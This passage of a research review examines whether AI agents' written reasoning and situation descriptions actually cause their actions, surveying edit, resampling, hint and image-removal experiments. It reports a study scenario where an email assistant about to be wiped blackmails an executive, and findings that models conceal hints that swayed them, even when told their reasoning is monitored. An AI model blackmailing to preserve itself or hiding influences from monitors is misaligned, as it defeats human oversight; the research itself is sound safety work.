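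In the paper's worked example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite totals. It then wrote that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest total, and pressed green. The action contradicted the calculation but matched the announced choice, so a test that compared only the announcement with the action would not have detected the contradiction. Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as the ideal rule when Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first. Its problem seems to have been too little exploration more than a general failure to act on what it had worked out.

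*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a version of this test with three buttons and smaller models. After reasoning correctly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took the right action 41.6 per cent of the time, and a model that the researchers had trained to read scientific papers did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 33 per cent. However, the two models reasoned correctly in only 13.7 and 16.5 per cent of steps, which is worse than guessing, so the 41.6 and 50.3 per cent figures come from a small and possibly unusual set of steps.

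*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the agent's picture of its situation from its choice of action more cleanly. The agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In separate runs, they asked it factual questions, such as whether it was holding the key. The agent's preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct. In three other examples, the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

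An accurate description doesn't guarantee a good plan, though. The agent may have used its picture of the grid but worked out a bad route. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation for a fast agent model called JEV, which answered questions about a simulated household almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, and no amount of extra facts had the same effect. The factual answers that Okcu and colleagues collected were still related to behaviour. Adding them to a statistical model modestly improved its predictions of when the agent would soon switch to a worse move.

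### Acting on an outdated picture

Sometimes an agent's action fits its stated picture of its situation, but the picture is out of date. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, give the example of a household agent that observes a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one. They call this failure to update "belief inertia".

They collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. To measure its belief at each stage, they added a yes-or-no question to the history and calculated

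β = [yes(h, q) − no(h, q)] − [yes(∅, q) − no(∅, q)]

Here yes(h, q) and no(h, q) are the model's scores for each answer after history h and question q. The second bracket uses an empty history to remove any general tendency to answer the question one way. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After the action but before the observation, its belief was strongly wrong, as if the agent had assumed the result. The observation moved the belief only slightly towards the truth.

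The measure matched what the agent wrote next in 96 per cent of cases where the written thought implied "no" and 92 per cent where it implied "yes". When the researchers kept only the two most recent turns, 95 per cent of the failures persisted, so a long history was not the main problem. When they added a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers selected all these cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so the results don't show how common the problem is overall.

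The agent with the knife would pass a test that only compared its reasoning with its actions, since searching is sensible if the knife is missing. Only a comparison with the scene would catch the mistake. Wang and colleagues also had agents write down what they expected, compare it with the new observation and update a written description before acting. Success rates rose by about 10 percentage points on average in agents trained to do this.

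### One belief behind reports and choices

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that a capable model's reports and choices come from related processes despite these failures. They tested whether a single hidden number z, interpreted as the model's degree of belief that something is true, could account for both. Their cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

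For each of 500 cases per domain, they requested 16 outputs in separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, two were rougher judgements of likelihood, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to test a patient. They assumed that the probability of choosing an action depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(action | z) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The researchers fitted α and β separately for each type of decision and required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They then estimated z for new cases from some of the outputs and predicted the rest.

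For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of this improvement over guessing. It was a much poorer guide to the choices of weaker models, which also depended on wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

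This is compatible with the knowing-doing gap, because Gemma2 27B is an older model and the button game required exploration over many steps, whereas Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions. They also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. When they sampled several reasoning passages for the same case, the choice of passage accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities two models stated afterward. A belief reported in a separate run, as in the grid experiment, may therefore differ from the belief behind a particular action.

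The stated probabilities predicted the decisions but could not have influenced them, because the two came from separate prompts. The hidden belief affects both the report and the action, as the pedestrian does in the crosswalk example, so a report can be a good measure of what drives an action without helping cause it.

### What a match or a mismatch supports

If an agent's text and actions agree often, and well above chance, we can justifiably use the text to predict its actions in similar situations. Such predictions are enough for a monitor who only needs a warning, but the example of Agent A showed that they are not enough for a supervisor who wants to change the action by correcting the text.

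If a mismatch remains after the thresholds and the judge have been checked, the text was a poor guide to that action. The text may still have had some influence, because the images may have outweighed it, or the agent may have planned badly from an accurate picture. Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement was a misleading sign of influence in both directions. ORION's text matched its actions well without affecting them, while Alpamayo-1.5's text affected its actions even though the two matched poorly.

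## Editing the picture while the world stays the same

To find out whether an agent's text influences its actions, researchers can change the text by hand and keep everything else the same. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent normally, and save its observations, the situation picture it wrote and the action it took.
2. Edit the picture.
3. Return the agent to the moment when it had just finished writing, with the same images, history and instructions, but with the edited picture in place of its own.
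4. Let it choose an action, and compare this with the original action.

The agent's action after an edit should be compared with its original action, even if the original was poor, because a model that drives badly may still follow its text closely. Manalu and colleagues therefore measure each new trajectory against the one the model plans from its own unedited text, not against a recorded human drive.

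The random choices have to stay the same too. For Alpamayo-R1, this means fixing the random seed so that its decoder starts from the same noise both times. Language agents usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, but experimenters can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word.

Researchers must also decide whether the agent can keep writing after the edit. If it must act immediately, the test measures how the action depends on the finished text. If it can keep writing, the test also covers the edited step's influence on later steps, but the agent may notice the error and correct it.

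### Types of edit

Suppose a driving model has written "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". An experimenter could edit this in five ways:

| Edit | What the model now acts on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No text | Whether the action depends on having any text |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | Whether the extra computation is enough without the meaning |
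| Negate | "No pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will not slow down" | Whether the action follows the meaning when most of the words stay the same |
| Rewrite with an error | "The pedestrian is waiting on the pavement, so I will keep my speed" | Whether the action follows a specific false picture |
| Swap | "The lane ahead is blocked, so I will move left" | Whether the action follows text the model wrote for another scene |

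Deletion is the crudest edit. It removes both the meaning of the text and the computation that comes with it, and it may leave the model with a format that was absent from its training. Replacing the text with filler, such as dots, preserves the length. If the model acts just as well with dots as with its own words, its performance did not depend on what the words meant.

Negation has a different weakness, because "I will not slow down" leaves open whether the car should keep its speed or accelerate. A rewrite with an error avoids this by giving the model a definite alternative. A swap has the advantage of using text the model wrote, so the style is familiar even though the content doesn't fit the scene.

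Negation and rewriting usually change both the description and the decision. Manalu and colleagues use a language model to check that these edits have changed the stated decision. This catches failed edits, but a large effect on the agent's actions could then come entirely from changing "I will slow down" rather than from changing the description of the pedestrian. To test whether the description affects the actions, an experimenter has to change it and keep the stated decision the same.

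### Controls and the net effect

The simplest control is to reinsert the unedited text the same way as the edited text. The agent should then repeat its original action. If it doesn't, an unintended difference in the procedure, such as a missing space or a different random seed, is affecting the result.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) used this control with language agents that manage files. Giving the agents their own reasoning back reproduced the saved results exactly in every case. But elsewhere in the study, repeating 400 decisions without any edit produced 18 rule-breaking commands instead of 21, although the software was supposed to take the most probable word each time. Mouseli and Moayedi warn against treating differences of this size as effects.

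A paraphrase control deals with sensitivity to wording. The experimenter rewords the text without changing its meaning, and measures how far the action shifts. Manalu and colleagues subtract this shift from the shift under the edit:

net effect = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the displacement error between the trajectory planned from the changed text and the one planned from the model's own text. The following invented example gives the car's distance along the road, in metres, after one, two and three seconds:

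| Text | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 8 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 8 | 14.5 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Negated | 9 | 17 | 26 | 4.0 |

The net effect of negation is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 metres. If the paraphrase had moved the trajectory by 3.8 metres, the net effect would be only 0.2 metres, and the model would be reacting mostly to the wording.

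Displacement error has no direction, so the net effect doesn't show whether the car did what the new text described. A car that braked harder after reading that the road was clear could also score 3.5 metres. Researchers need to check the manoeuvre as well as the distance.

The paraphrase should also change about as much of the text as the edit does, which is sometimes impossible. *Compared to What?* (2026) tried this with patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Changing the patient's gender altered a single word, which a paraphrase could match exactly. Edits that made the message sound uncertain or colourful changed a median of 57 and 53 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and the matching paraphrases often changed fewer. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the net effect look larger than it is. It does not weaken a finding of no effect, because the edit had no more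 effect than a control that was too mild.

### From multiple-choice questions to agents

Most of these edits come from research on language models that answer questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning short, added mistakes to it, replaced it with dots or paraphrased it.

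The influence of the reasoning varied widely between subjects. It changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. Adding mistakes to the reasoning produced almost the same ranking of subjects. How much the reasoning influenced answers also had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model depended on it more there than in any other subject except algebra.

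Dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone could not explain the gains on the other questions. Paraphrasing made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to learn how the model really reached its answers. Each test could rule out one way the stated reasoning might be unfaithful, but they could not be sure they had thought of every way.

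Larger models often depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in three newer models. When they corrupted one reasoning step and made the model continue from there, it depended more on the text if the task was harder for it.

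Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the reasoning carries no signal for a monitor. This is too strong, because a text can predict an action without causing it, as the stated probabilities did in Smolin and Wilder's study. But their result is a good reason not to generalise from one test to all situations. A driving model's actions might depend on its text at a complicated junction but not on an empty motorway.

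Two projects applied such edits to agents, but neither provides much evidence about actions. Khanzadeh's Project Ariadne, from January 2026, defines four edits: flipping a step's logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise, and exchanging cause and effect. The experiments used only the first edit, on an agent built on GPT-4o, and another language model judged whether the agent's answers had changed.

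Khanzadeh describes no paraphrase control. This matters most for mathematics, where the answers usually changed. Because the agent wrote its later steps afresh, some answers might have changed after a rewording that kept the meaning, or with no edit at all. The agent also only answered questions and did not have to act in an environment.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* (2025) is designed for agents that look things up with tools. It holds the retrieved evidence fixed and compares the answers an agent gives after its own reasoning, after edited reasoning and after no reasoning. It measures whether the evidence supports each answer. This is useful for judging reliability, but it could miss edits that change the answer without changing whether the evidence supports it.

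### An agent with files and locks

Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment is closer to this report's subject because the agent has to keep track of a changing world and act in it. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later it learns from messages that a file's lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked, so it has to work this out from the history.

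The researchers saved 400 decisions from each of two models, then supplied different text before the action. The table gives the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule:

| Text before the action | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct list of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
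| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Some of these percentages come from few attempts (the 82 per cent is 23 out of 28), but the agent's own reasoning has a large advantage in both models. Dots had no effect, which again rules out extra computation as the explanation.

The correct list was a perfect picture of the situation, but it helped surprisingly little. Qwen3-8B acted more readily, issuing 148 move commands instead of 79 and checking a file's status 18 times instead of 155. It often moved files that the list showed as locked, and its total violations rose from 21 to 32. The list may have failed partly because it did not resemble the model's usual reasoning. It also did not include a next step.

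In a second experiment, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43, close to the 45 in which it did so when the file really was unlocked. The same swap took Qwen3.5-9B from 0 to 41 out of 104. In those cases, the agents followed the swapped reasoning even though the history still showed that the file was locked.

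The result was less clear when the agent had to infer the current state from an announced switch. Qwen3-8B still followed the exchanged reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the exchange raised the number only from 7 to 12 out of 303. But this model's own reasoning rarely led it to move the file even when the file was unlocked (12 pairs), so the two texts led to almost the same actions and exchanging them could show little effect.

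### Changing the facts but not the plan

Swapping the reasoning replaces all of its text, including the conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore also tried changing only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, for instance from "locked" to "unlocked". As a control, they put the same words in capital letters, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. This had almost no effect.

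Reversing the facts changed what the agents would report. Qwen3-8B's score for answering "locked" rather than "unlocked" fell from 8.3 with the capitals to 2.5 with the edit, on a logarithmic scale where zero means both answers are equally likely. The edit also made the command to move the locked file more probable, with about 28 per cent of the effect of a full exchange. But across both models, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair.

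In one example, the edited reasoning listed a file as unlocked but still contained the instruction "don't touch" and a plan to deal with another file. The agent carried out the plan. This fits what Lin and colleagues found when they made the opposite edit. Their driving model also followed its stated decision when the scene description supported a different one.

The agent may still have relied on the word "locked" in its description when it wrote the plan, and then needed only the plan when it acted. Editing the text after the plan is written comes too late to detect this. The experimenter would have to change the description first and let the agent write a new plan, which gives the agent a chance to object to the change.

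### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to all these tests is that the model would often never have produced the edited text. A language model continues what it has already written, so it may handle a sentence that doesn't fit unusually. It might ignore the sentence or correct it as a mistake, which would make the text seem less influential than it normally is. It might also overreact. A planner could brake because a garbled sentence is strange input, and the experimenter would then overestimate how much the planner normally depends on the text.

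Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose resampling as a solution in *Thought Branches*. The model generates many possible next sentences from the same point, and the researchers choose one with the meaning they want instead of writing a replacement themselves. The model then continues from that sentence. Any difference in what follows comes from text the model could plausibly have written there.

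The researchers compared resampling with ordinary edits in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model elsewhere mostly had almost no effect. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail completely.

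The immediate reactions differed less. The model carried on as if nothing had been inserted in 11 per cent of cases after a resampled sentence, compared with 25 to 28 per cent after the other kinds. It changed its plan in 67 per cent of cases after a resampled sentence and 62 to 65 per cent after the others. The resampled sentences may also have been more relevant. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything, while a sentence generated on the spot is likely to address the plan being considered. Relevance may therefore explain part of the larger effect. This is a good argument for resampling in practice, but it makes the effect harder to attribute to naturalness alone.

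Because a model may restate an idea after someone removes it, Macar and colleagues also resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted the rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. The models' stated motive therefore seems to have had little influence on what they did, though the researchers consider this only suggestive, since the motive might affect a model internally without depending on those sentences.

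A further experiment suggests that editing one sentence can miss an influence that builds up over many. The researchers gave a model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied more and more of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model became gradually more likely to give the wrong answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

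Resampling has its own problems. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in their main analysis, which would take a lot of compute for a driving model with several cameras. The more serious problem for situation pictures is that a competent model almost never writes the false statement the experimenter needs. If a pedestrian is in plain view, thousands of samples might not include a single "the road is clear". Resampling would work in fog or at dusk, where the model sometimes writes that the road is clear and sometimes that it isn't, but the results might not apply to clear conditions.

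### When the edit changes how the model works

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) provides direct evidence that models treat edited text differently. The researchers studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers, which the model does in steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit in one step, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match (here, to 641).

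On average, it did so in 39.3 per cent of cases. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. The model therefore seemed to use only some of the steps.

The results looked different when the researchers let the model continue after the error. In 44 of the 60 continuations they read, the model explicitly noticed the mistake and corrected it. In 8, it carried the error through and then simply gave the right answer, and in 6, it invented an extra step that cancelled the error. Only 2 ended with the wrong sum.

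The final answer was unchanged in 58 of the 60 cases, so, as with Project Ariadne, a test that checked only the answer could miss the influence of the written corrections. Kang and colleagues make this criticism of the test in which Lanham and colleagues added mistakes. They also argue that even an apparent correction is ambiguous, because the model may have detected the error only by comparing it with an answer it already had.

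They then tested whether the model was relying less on the altered number because it looked wrong. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a network draws on each earlier word. The researchers recorded the model's attention on other, unedited sums and forced it to use the same pattern on the edited ones. The share of results that matched the altered number in the 511 step rose from 21.1 to 73.3 per cent. Attention recorded from other edited sums gave only 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. Forcing the attention is an unnatural intervention, so 73.3 per cent may not be the model's normal degree of reliance, but the increase is good evidence that the ordinary edit had reduced that reliance.

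A simpler change had an even larger effect. The number 511 appears twice, first as the result of one step and then as the start of the next. Changing only the first mention altered the next result in 9.4 per cent of cases, and changing only the second altered it in 21.1 per cent. When the researchers changed both, the next result changed to match every time. Similarly, the model's final answer never changed when they altered only the last statement of the sum, but it changed in 99.2 per cent of cases when they altered the last two.

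Editing only one mention would suggest that the model mostly ignored the number, while editing both would suggest that it depended on the number completely. An edit to a situation picture should therefore change every statement that asserts or implies the fact. This is easy in a one-sentence driving explanation, but the camera images still show the pedestrian and act like a second, unedited mention. Removing the disagreement between the text and the images requires changing the scene as well.

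## Changing the world or the task and watching both picture and action

Instead of editing the agent's text, a researcher can change what the agent observes, then let it write a new picture and choose a new action. In the crosswalk example, the researcher might use image-editing software to remove the pedestrian from the camera images. The text and the action can each change or stay the same, so there are four possible results:

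| | The car now keeps its speed | The car still brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **The text now reads "clear"** | Both changed | Only the picture changed |
| **The text still reads "pedestrian"** | Only the action changed | Neither changed |

The most informative result is a change in the action alone. If the text is the same word for word and the random seed is fixed, the change must have come through a bypass rather than through the text, though the text may still have some influence in other situations.

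If only the stated picture changed, the model wrote "clear" instead of "pedestrian" but still braked. It may ignore its text, or the images may contain another reason to brake, such as a red light. If neither the picture nor the action changed, the edit may have failed, or the model may write "pedestrian" wherever it detects crosswalk stripes and brake because of that text.

When the picture and the action both change, the agent may or may not have used its picture to choose the action. The hypothetical Agents A and B would both give this result, although A responds mostly to the images and B mostly to its text. The test measures only the total effect on the action and cannot divide it between the two routes. To separate them, the researcher would have to save the text written for the edited scene and supply it with the original images, which is another editing experiment.

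The new picture and the new action may not agree. When Manalu and colleagues removed objects from driving scenes, the text stopped citing them, but the new trajectory sometimes contradicted the new text.

The stated picture and the action can also change by chance, so the researcher needs to know how often each changes when the input stays the same. Mayumu and colleagues found that a new random seed usually changes Alpamayo-R1's text.

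### Hints that models use but do not mention

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were influenced by the position of the stockings and never mentioned it. Researchers run a similar test on language models by planting a cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

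*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test for chains of thought. One of its cues was a set of example questions whose correct answer was always the same letter. Models often switched to that letter and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested newer models that had learned to reason at length before answering. These models also frequently failed to mention hints that had changed their answers.

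Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the result with their three smaller models. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. When the hint was in metadata or black squares, nearly all of them omitted it.

These rates depend on what counts as a mention. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counted a mention only if the text acknowledged that the hint affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a more lenient keyword search and found matches in about 87.5 per cent of models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their visible answers. The models would therefore seem much less open about the hints to someone who read only the answers than to someone who also read the reasoning.

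### Does leaving out a hint make the text unfaithful?

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* takes the strict view that an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava reply that such an explanation may just be incomplete. A network's computation is spread over billions of operations, so no readable account could include every influence.

They offer two new pieces of evidence. First, they replaced each text that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one. In those cases, the text had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. But in many settings most answers stayed the same without the text, so the result gives limited support to the idea that these texts are merely incomplete.

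Second, they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses following the hint would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for the other hints.

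Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because the model can mention the hint and sometimes does. However, a model that mentioned it in 13 per cent of its responses to each question would also reach about 0.9 with sixteen attempts. A supervisor normally reads one response, which would usually not mention the hint.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If the text omits a hint that influenced the answer, it fails to name a cause of the answer, but the answer may still depend on the text, as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results and the gradual build-up that Macar and colleagues found both illustrate. The omission is still a serious fault for a supervisor, because it is hard to correct an influence that the text never mentions.

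Models may also have little reason to mention hints. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that statements in a chain of thought usually help with the task, and that reporting a hint often does not. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad and asks whether it contains enough information for a monitor to use. That standard is sensible for difficult tasks, where the model needs the scratchpad, but less reassuring for hints the model can follow without writing out any reasoning.

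The test is also becoming harder to run. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and almost never in some settings. If a hint doesn't change the answer, there is no influence to acknowledge in the text. The post still defends this kind of test, as its title indicates.

### Cues that arrive through an agent's tools

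Agents get much of their information about their circumstances from emails, files and other tool output. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are as open about cues from these sources as about cues from the user. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, placing the same words either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the user.

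Every model recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by chance. Each scenario appeared with two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match half the time. Models matched between 43 and 58 per cent of the time in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue, but the cue could have made the model take a position without determining which one. If models ignore cues in tool outputs more often than cues in messages, some of them would be right not to acknowledge the cue, because it didn't influence their answer.

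### Editing what the explanation cites

A planted cue tests whether a model mentions something the researcher chose. With image editing, the researcher can instead start with something the model gave as a reason.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes a test in which a model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer. A second model picks out a visual feature that the explanation cites, such as a red traffic light, and an image editor changes it, perhaps by turning the light green. The first model then answers and explains again. A judge model checks whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the change, and the first model passes only if both do.

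Across 120 photographs, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score fell to 0.56 when another language model chose the edits and judged the results, a change almost as large as some of the differences between models.

This version assumed that changing a cited feature should change the model's output in a predictable way. But a model may cite several features that are each enough to justify the answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car without headlights. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation does not cite the missing feature.

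The newer version has 300 tests, including 80 on driving scenes. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 overall and between 0.47 and 0.65 on driving. Their answers generally fitted the edited images better than their explanations did. Models sometimes corrected their answer but still cited the feature that the editor had removed, which is close to the result where only the action changes.

In both versions, the model explains itself after answering, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. The method tests only whether the explanation names a real cause of the answer. Ding and colleagues treat a pass as weak evidence, because it means only that these particular edits did not reveal an inconsistency.

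A model's explanation may even name the causes of its answer better when it is written after the answer and so can't have influenced it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each of several thousand photographs and calculated the correlation between how much the removal shifted the model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned the object. Averaged over eight models, the correlation was 0.20 for explanations written before the answer and 0.30 for those written afterwards on one dataset, and 0.13 and 0.26 on the other. A model that explains itself afterwards can fit the text to the answer it has already given, without also having to use the text to find one.

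### Removing objects from driving scenes

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used object removal to find out what influences Alpamayo-R1's driving. They call their method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. Software outlined every object it detected in 210 street scenes, and an image model then replaced one object at a time with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. This produced 3,062 edited images. (Foutter and colleagues also used inpainted images, to test their critic Pinocchio.)

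For each image, Panda and colleagues averaged several trajectories proposed by the model and measured how far this average moved when they removed an object. Removing a bus moved it by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light had more than three times the effect of removing a green one. These averages seem reasonable for a model that responds to the road.

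The results for individual objects were much less stable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40 per cent of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three, and about 6 per cent of all objects kept their exact rank. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation could also explain much of the instability, and they don't report how far the average trajectory moves when only the seed changes.

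They also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. This prevented a removed object from remaining visible elsewhere, but the model does not normally drive this way.

Most importantly for testing situation pictures, they recorded the trajectories but not the explanations, so their results show whether the action changed but not whether the text changed with it. If the trajectory moved when a truck disappeared, the original explanation might have cited the truck, a pedestrian or neither.

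### Shadows and other traces of the edit

An edited image can mislead in two ways. If the editor removes a pedestrian but leaves the shadow, the model may still infer that someone is there, and it would then be reasonable for neither its stated picture nor its action to change. The editor may also introduce something unintended, such as a smudge that makes the car brake or an unnoticed change elsewhere in the scene.

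Driving models can also receive evidence from outside the edited image. Alpamayo-R1 uses the car's recent motion as an input. If the recorded driver had already begun braking for the pedestrian, this input would still include the braking after the edit removed the pedestrian. The model might keep slowing down for that reason alone.

In the 2026 version, Ding and colleagues check their edits automatically. An edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels in the target area change and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it do. These limits can allow an incomplete edit or a fairly large accidental one. Still, the check agreed with two human annotators on 90 and 95 per cent of edits, so most edits were probably usable.

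A good control is to run the editor without asking it to remove anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports this for one model on 500 examples:

| Order | Answer changed after object removal | Answer changed after editing without removal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Explanation first | 13.8% | 8.0% |

Removing an object had a real effect in both cases. But when the model wrote its explanation first, the control changed more than half as many answers as removing the object did. A researcher who omitted the control would attribute all the changed answers to the missing object. This is particularly relevant to agents that describe their situation before acting, because a tiny change in the image may lead to different text and then to a different action.

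*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blurs random parts of a robot's camera images instead of editing them realistically, and measures how much the robot's next action changes. After many repetitions, it gives the highest scores to the regions whose blurring changes the action most. It then calculates how much of the highest-scoring area is irrelevant background rather than the robot or the objects it needs.

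*Embodied Interpretability* reports that robots that relied more on the background were less successful in new environments. It lists shadows among the distractions, so a shadow left behind by an editor could well influence a robot's action. Blurred patches are unnatural too, but blurring does not require an editor to invent what was behind an object.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any stated pictures. If a robot described its surroundings, a researcher could compare the objects it mentioned with the regions that influenced its action. A match would be evidence that the description names real causes of the action, but the robot could still have acted without using the description.

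### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Researchers can also leave the images untouched and change the task. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) does this with the Semantic-Action Transfer Benchmark (SAT-Bench), which gives a robot model the same image and arm position with two different instructions, such as "pick up the black bowl" and "pick up the ramekin". Because nothing else differs, any systematic change in the action must come from the instruction.

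Their main subject is OpenVLA, the robot model that writes no reasoning. Its actions consist of seven numbers, which control the arm and gripper. The researchers measure the difference between two actions as

D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖

where σ contains the usual spread of each of the seven numbers. Dividing by it prevents a number with a naturally large range from dominating the result.

To control for paraphrasing, Jin and colleagues reworded instructions without changing the target and measured D for each rewording. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, so an action counts as responding to a new target only if it changes more than it did for 95 per cent of the paraphrases. For OpenVLA and named objects, the threshold was 2.285.

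In one set of tests, the new instruction names another object. In a second, it gives the object's position, as in "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", so the target has to be found in the image. A separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, received the same material and had to identify the target. Each row of the table covers 600 examples:

| Robot model | How the instruction gives the target | Qwen2.5-VL recovers the target | Robot's action responds |
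|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | By name | 100.0% | 6.8% |
| OpenVLA | By position | 95.8% | 7.7% |
| Octo | By name | 100.0% | 42.7% |
| Octo | By position | 95.8% | 37.5% |

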